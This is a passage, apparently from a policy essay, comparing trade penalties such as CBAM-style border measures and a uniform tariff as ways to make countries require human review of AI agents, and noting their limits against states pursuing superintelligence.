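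This plan is more practical than a copy of CBAM because it avoids measuring the autonomy in each product. Customs officials would still have to find out whether a product's supply chain had used uncertified AI, which a uniform tariff like Nordhaus's would not require. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The standards they sketch concern the licensing of powerful models and data centres, so members would have to add a rule on human review.

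Either penalty would work best for ordinary commercial uses of agents. For example, a country might accept human review of insurance claims to keep its access to a large market. But a state that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to stop pursuing it to avoid a 3% tariff.
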